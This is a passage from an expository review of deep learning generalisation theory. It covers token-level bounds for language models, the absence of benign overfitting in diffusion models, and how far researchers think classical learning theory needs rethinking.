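The token-level bounds cover new continuations of contexts from the data, averaged over those contexts. They do not cover new contexts or the text a model generates, where each token becomes part of the context for the next and early mistakes can affect everything after them. Finzi and colleagues list both new contexts and the quality of generated text among the questions their theory leaves open.

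Some evidence suggests that the bounded quantity is still relevant to other tasks. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, Lotfi and colleagues estimated the loss on redrawn tokens and found a correlation of 97.9% with average accuracy on other data sets. But they compared only a few models from one family, which all improve with size. They also found worse bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the originals, because training a model for dialogue makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. A bound on the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure how well the chat model answers questions.

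Many people value language models for tasks that are unlike their training text or specified only in the prompt. Neither these theorems nor the classical ones cover a change in the source of the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the mysteries are "arguably deeper" in the era of language and diffusion models than they were a decade or two ago. For language models, the small generalisation gap is easier to explain than why the training loss falls so regularly with scale, or why a lower loss brings so many other abilities.

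### Diffusion models and the return of the U

Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise. During training, the network receives images with varying amounts of added noise and learns to estimate the *score*, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps.

In July 2026, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues argued in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that diffusion models show neither benign overfitting nor double descent in most practical settings. One might have expected both, because the training looks like ordinary regression.

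In regression, an exact fit determines the function only at the training inputs, so a method that overfits benignly can confine its spikes to those points. A diffusion model trains on every noisy version of each image, so its training loss constrains it throughout the surrounding space. The model minimizes training loss by learning the score of the training set, which at low noise points back to the nearest training image, but it minimizes test loss by learning the score of the whole distribution of images.

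In a one-dimensional example, the training set's score and the true score can differ so much that no function is close to both. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and one training point lies at 1, far from any other. We add noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 and look at the position 1.1. The training set's score there is −0.1/0.1² = −10, pointing strongly back to the training point, while the true score is −1.1/1.01, or about −1.1. With σ = 0.01, the two scores at 1.01 are −100 and about −1.

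The conflict disappears only if the training points are so dense that their noisy versions overlap. On a line this takes on the order of 1/σ points, but the number grows exponentially with dimension. Farghly and colleagues prove that training and test loss can both be small only if the number of training examples satisfies

n ≥ (8·σ·√d)^(−d′/2)

Here d is the number of coordinates, d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and σ is the noise at the smallest level that matters for the loss. The result holds for any network architecture. If training gives equal weight to all noise levels down to zero, no amount of data is enough.

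The formula is less decisive for real images than the paper suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the right-hand side exceeds 1 only if σ is below about 0.0023. With an intrinsic dimension of 30, a value we chose for illustration, the formula requires about 200,000 images at σ = 0.001 and about 10²⁰ at σ = 0.0001. But in the paper's own noise process, σ is about 0.0045 at a time of 10⁻⁵, the smaller of the two cut-offs it describes as common. This is above the 0.0023 threshold, so the formula sets no minimum number of images there. The practical claim therefore rests more on the experiments.

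Farghly and colleagues trained diffusion models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a million steps, using a U-Net, a standard network for diffusion, and varying its width. The narrowest networks produced poor images, wider ones produced plausible new images, and the widest reproduced training images. As width increased, test loss fell and then rose. In a smaller experiment with random features, regression showed double descent, while test loss for the diffusion version again fell and then rose, levelling off at large widths.

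A linear model shows what happens to the second descent. With fewer examples than coordinates, the training data do not vary at all in some directions. Minimum-norm regression puts no weight on those directions. A diffusion model's training inputs vary there only because of the added noise, so the best fit treats the true images as having no variation there. It therefore puts a weight of about 1/σ² on those directions, which is very large when the noise level σ is low. The fit is also unique, so a preference for small weights cannot pick out a better solution that fits the training data equally well.

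The researchers forced overfitting by using few images and training for unusually long, so the result does not mean that diffusion models in use are overfitted. Two ordinary features of training help prevent overfitting. The first is that one network usually handles all noise levels, which in the linear model has the same effect as a ridge penalty at low noise. The second is early stopping. When the researchers stopped training the U-Nets at the best point, test loss no longer rose with width, so a large network did harm only when it fit its training data too closely.

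## How widely is it held that the theory must be rethought?

Most specialists who write on the subject, whether or not they call for a new theory, now say that neither the size of a network nor the capacity of its model class explains how well it generalises. They agree much less about what follows from this. Nobody seems to have polled researchers on the question, so we can judge only from what they choose to publish.

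### A handful of interviews

The closest thing to a survey is *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), for which Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues asked a handful of prominent researchers why the field had not made progress towards understanding deep learning, and whether it ever would.

Several of the researchers rejected the premise. Kyunghyun Cho responded by asking what we did not understand. Preetum Nakkiran, who led the experiments on double descent in deep networks, said there had been progress, though it was less formal and quantitative than he had hoped. He argued that if we understood nothing, nobody could guess what adding one more parameter to a model would do, but practitioners have good intuitions about many such choices. Andrew Gordon Wilson said that "the real crisis is a failure to acknowledge progress". He listed overparametrisation, double descent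 and benign overfitting among the things researchers already understood.

Zachary Lipton was more pessimistic, and thought that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014. But he also thought that people overstate how well theory explained older methods. Linear models and kernel machines did well on hard problems only after experts had designed good features by hand, and no theory explained what made a feature good. Deep learning algorithms learn features themselves, so theorists now feel they have to explain that step. The experiments of Belkin and colleagues partly support him, since their kernel machines, without hand-designed features, did much worse on CIFAR-10 than good neural networks.

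Interviews like these show the range of respectable opinion, but not how many people hold each view. The editors chose whom to interview, and they asked about understanding deep learning in general, not about whether the classical theory of generalisation needs replacing.

### Prizes, citations and opening sentences

The 2016 random-label paper by Zhang and colleagues won a best-paper award at ICLR 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. The award shows that the judges thought the experiment important within months of its appearance, but not that they accepted the claim in the paper's title. Citations are even weaker evidence of agreement, since Wilson and other opponents cite the paper to disagree with it.

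Belkin wrote in the 2021 review *Fit without fear* that theory had "lagged far behind" the practical success of neural networks, but that the gap was starting to close. Bartlett and colleagues, in a survey from the same year, still treated classical theory as part of the explanation for that success.

The wording is no milder five years later. Lavie and colleagues call double descent a "striking departure" from the classical picture. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, say that classical theory provides valuable guarantees but "often fails to explain" how very large networks behave in practice. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) is the bluntest, stating that classical frameworks predicted dramatic overfitting and that experiments contradict them.

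This last claim rests on confusing the textbook rule of thumb with the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that exact fitting could not contradict the theorems. Some people who write that "classical theory" has failed may therefore be objecting only to the rule.

Introductions also follow conventions. In the blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a researcher admits to having opened many paper drafts by saying that deep learning is hugely successful and that nobody really understands why. The researcher thinks the claim about understanding was probably fair in 2015, but wonders whether it still is after seven years of papers on the subject. Pointing to an unsolved puzzle is a convenient way to justify a new paper. Huang and Deng have a similar incentive, since they go on to offer statistical physics as a way to fill the gap.

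Summaries for a wider audience can overstate the results. IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, writes in its summary of the survey by Bartlett and colleagues that the second descent "is the benign overfitting regime". That would make the regression example with twice as many features as training examples benign, although its excess risk was 3.5 times the noise variance.

### Textbooks and courses

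Textbooks are better evidence of what a field considers settled, because their authors have less to gain from exaggerating a puzzle. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* warned that a model with zero training error would typically generalise poorly. The 2025 Welch Labs video *What the Books Get Wrong about AI* credits that book and others like it with shaping how a generation of practitioners thought about complexity.

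By contrast, the generalisation chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free online textbook, says that bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity "cannot explain why neural networks generalize". It describes double descent as one of several strange patterns. Another is that practitioners can often improve a network by making it larger, even when it already fits its training data perfectly. The claim that traditional complexity measures fail to account for the generalisation of deep networks was provocative in 2016, and the textbook now includes an exercise on in what sense they fail.

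The book's practical advice has changed less. It keeps the old rule that training a model until it fits noisy data exactly is typically a bad idea, and it calls early stopping crucial when labels are noisy. It also keeps weight decay, but suggests a different reason for it. The usual amounts are too small to stop a network from fitting arbitrary labels, so weight decay may help by favouring solutions that suit the data.

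The book also recommends thinking of networks as nonparametric models, whose complexity grows with the amount of data. Its example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which never makes a training error and, according to the book, converges to the best possible predictor under mild conditions. Gerbelot and colleagues make the same comparison, but specify that some continuous rule must get every label right. This condition matters because, with noisy labels, the nearest-neighbour rule's error stays above the lowest possible however much data there is. The comparison therefore explains how a method can fit clean data exactly and still predict well, but it does not explain benign overfitting.

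Lipton is one of the textbook's authors, so we shouldn't count the book and his interview as two independent opinions.

Courses have kept more of the old material. In his 2027 Oxford course, *Foundations of Machine Learning*, Kasy teaches probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the framework behind the classical guarantees, as one of the foundations of supervised learning, and covers deep networks later, among the methods. The Boston University course mentioned earlier still uses polynomials to show that too much flexibility raises test error. Lecturers may keep this material because it works for smaller models, or because rewriting a course takes time. Keeping it shows that they find the theory worth knowing, but they may also think it doesn't explain deep networks.

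### How much needs rethinking?

Someone who says the theory needs rethinking may mean only that the rule against fitting training data exactly is unreliable. Hardly anyone in this debate still disputes that. Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Wilson, who rejects its conclusion, both accept it.

A stronger claim is that bounds covering a whole model class can't explain why networks generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter hedge this claim with "may be unable" in their title. Wilson accepts it for VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, and defenders of uniform convergence have not yet refuted it for deep networks.

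Opinion divides over the strongest claim, that we need a different kind of theory altogether. In lectures written up by Gerbelot and colleagues, Nathan Srebro makes the most detailed case that we can keep most of the old theory.

Srebro told his audience that "we probably understand about 95% of double descent". His explanation uses the random features that Belkin and colleagues tested on MNIST. Below the interpolation threshold, each extra feature enlarges the set of functions that the model can represent, so the number of features controls complexity. Above the threshold, adding features makes the norm that the method minimises a better approximation to the Gaussian kernel norm, which improves predictions if a small kernel norm suits the problem. The horizontal axis therefore measures the quality of the approximation beyond the threshold. Curth and colleagues later argued similarly that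 the axis changes its meaning there.

Srebro's second example is filling in the missing entries of an n × n table. The model is a product of two matrices with d columns each, so its rank is at most d, and we observe nk of the entries. When d is below k, the limit on rank controls complexity. When d is above k, the method can fit every observed entry, and it returns the fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) among those of rank at most d. If a small nuclear norm is the right preference, the limit on rank is only a hindrance, and raising d removes it. He thinks the same happens in neural networks, where the ideal is an infinitely large network and every real network is a truncated version of it.

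The other 5% is benign overfitting. Srebro considers it predictable in least-squares regression, but calls a more general account a big challenge and fairly different from how people used to think about overfitting. The percentages are a lecturer's informal estimate and concern double descent, not the success of deep learning as a whole.

He thinks the larger mystery is computational. The class of all programs up to T bits long is finite and has a capacity of about T, so by the classical bounds, a number of examples proportional to T is enough to learn any rule that such a program can express. In principle, that covers almost anything a programmer could write. But no feasible method can search through all the programs for one that fits.

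Networks face the same difficulty in the worst case. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee better predictions than guessing, even when a tiny network with one hidden layer generated the labels without noise. Yet gradient descent usually succeeds on real data. Srebro concludes that reality must have some property that makes networks easy to train, and that researchers have only begun to work out what it is. It is not enough that a network can approximate reality well, since that is also true in the hard cases. He therefore also wants new theory, but mostly about optimisation and which solutions it favours.

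### Statistics or teaching?

Boaz Barak does not think a better measure of complexity would be enough. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, he argues that deep learning uses the equations of statistics for a radically different process, which he compares to teaching mathematics to a student.

| | Fitting a statistical model | Teaching a student |
|---|---|---|
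| Mixing different kinds of data | Can make the task harder | Usually helps |
| Extra data or practice | Brings diminishing returns | Can suddenly unlock an ability |
| Choice of objective and data set | Matters a great deal | Matters less |
| Difficulty of examples | Often much the same | Varies, and students agree on which are hard |

In the statistical case, halving the error typically takes four times as many examples, so a method that needed n examples to reach 90% accuracy needs about 3n more to reach 95%.

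Barak's main evidence is self-supervised learning. A network first learns to represent images without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts, and a linear classifier then learns the labels from this representation. Several different objectives for the first stage have given similar results. Barak and others also joined the early layers of a self-supervised network to the later layers of one trained on labels, and the combination lost little accuracy. This suggests that two very different objectives produced similar internal representations.

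The comparison fits some rows of the table better than others. Arpit and colleagues found something like the last row when their network got the same real images right from 100 different starting points. The claim about sudden abilities is weaker. Barak illustrates it with benchmark results for Google's PaLM language model, but acknowledges that the plots include only three model sizes. Huang and Deng note that performance varies predictably with model size, data and computation across wide ranges, which looks more like ordinary diminishing returns.

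Classical theory can handle the final linear step of Barak's example if the representation is small compared with the number of labels. The stage that learns the representation still needs explaining, and Lipton thinks theorists never had an explanation for it. Barak suspects that a full theory of deep learning doesn't exist, and thinks that the statistical view "cannot provide the complete picture". He uses "classical statistics" to mean the older textbook version, which he says many statisticians have moved beyond.

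### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues proposed a new kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics. Mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects through space, and they want a similar account of how training moves a network through the space of possible weights. They want it to predict measurable quantities in typical cases, whereas classical theory gives bounds that hold in the worst case.

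They think this is feasible because researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, which is more detail than scientists in most fields can get about the systems they study. Progress is hard because the architecture, data and training method interact in complicated ways.

One success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best learning rate usually changes when engineers widen a network, and searching for it again on a very large model is expensive. Theorists write it as

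learning rate = η₀ · widthᶜ

and ask which exponent c, together with similar choices for the starting weights, lets training behave sensibly as the width goes to infinity. Every workable choice leads to one of two outcomes. Either the network's features stay frozen during training, or they continue to change. Most tasks need features that change, which settles the exponents. The best η₀ then hardly depends on the width, so engineers can tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. If c is −1, for example, a network 64 times as wide needs a learning rate 64 times smaller. The theory assumes infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

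Another result is that, under several methods of full-batch gradient descent, a realistic network closely follows the path of a smooth descent with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss. The learning rate affects the penalty's strength. Simon and colleagues consider this effect stronger than that of the penalty on gradient length that Geiping and colleagues tested.

Neither result explains why a network that could fit random labels predicts well on real ones. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet understood how such changes to the path affect the final trained network. So far, learning mechanics has predicted the course of training better than it has explained the generalisation gap.

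They also don't reject classical theory. They write that it "built a strong foundation", and they call the statistical approach complementary to their own. They cite Wilson for the idea that networks are biased towards simple functions that generalise well, which they think captures an important principle. They also expect some version of the compression account to be right. But they think it is still unexplained how training produces the bias or the compression. Wilson describes much the same gap, saying it is an open question why larger models favour compressible solutions. Despite their titles, the two papers disagree less about the facts than about whether filling this gap amounts to a new theory.

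### What physicists offer

Simon and colleagues say that their proposal owes much to physicists, who have arguably been building a mechanics of learning already. Huang and Deng review this work. Statistical physicists explain the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule, and hope to treat a network's weights the same way. The training loss corresponds to energy, and the randomness of SGD acts somewhat like temperature. The interpolation threshold resembles a phase transition, because the variance of the fitted model becomes infinite there, as it did in the formula for linear regression.

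The most exact results are for infinitely wide networks whose features barely change during training. Training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so theorists can calculate its test error. Newer mean-field theories describe how the population of units evolves. They allow the features to change, but their equations are harder to solve.

Huang and Deng openly acknowledge weaknesses in the analogies. Comparisons between loss functions and the energy of disordered magnets depend on assumptions that nobody has verified for practical networks. A different problem affects the popular idea that flat solutions generalise better, because measured flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's incoming weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10, which changes the measured flatness but none of the predictions. Physicists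 try to avoid this problem by measuring how much volume the good solutions occupy around a given point.

This tradition is not new either, since physicists described a double descent curve in 1989. Rethinking the theory could therefore mean paying more attention to another old theory that developed alongside the classical one.

### The strongest rejections

Hoogland rejects classical theory more completely than anyone else discussed here. In *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, he writes that classical theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives. He recommends building on singular learning theory, a Bayesian approach developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Its supporters want to understand training as a series of phase transitions that depend on the geometry of the loss. Simon and colleagues believe these supporters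 share their goal but use different tools.

The table arranges the main positions roughly from the mildest to the most radical.

| Who | What they think fails | What they would keep or use |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbelot and colleagues | Network size as a measure of complexity | Capacity bounds with a better measure, such as a norm |
| Wilson | VC dimension and Rademacher complexity | PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds |
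| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Several standard generalisation bounds | Extensions of the theory of linear models, as a partial account |
| Huang and Deng | Classical explanations of very large networks | Worst-case guarantees, alongside statistical physics |
| Simon and colleagues | Any account that leaves out how training works | Simplicity and compression as principles to explain |
| Barak | Statistics as a complete account | Statistics as one view among several |
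| Hoogland | Classical theory's assumptions and aims | Singular learning theory |

Other researchers doubt that the puzzles deserve so much attention. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that there is little evidence that double descent and similar phenomena occur in real applications, so explaining them one by one may do little for the wider field.

*Quick Paper Review*, an April 2026 response to Simon and colleagues, reports a more general pessimism about theory "basically everywhere", among people who build AI systems, academic researchers, and all but three or four independent AI safety groups. This is one reviewer's impression, and even if it is accurate, it is poor evidence for the revisionist view, because people who have given up on theory may not think a new one would do better.

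The reviewer soon became less pessimistic. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes how the reviewer went back to the theoretical literature, including the "bombshell" papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter, and talked to past collaborators. The reviewer found some of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks much more interesting than expected.
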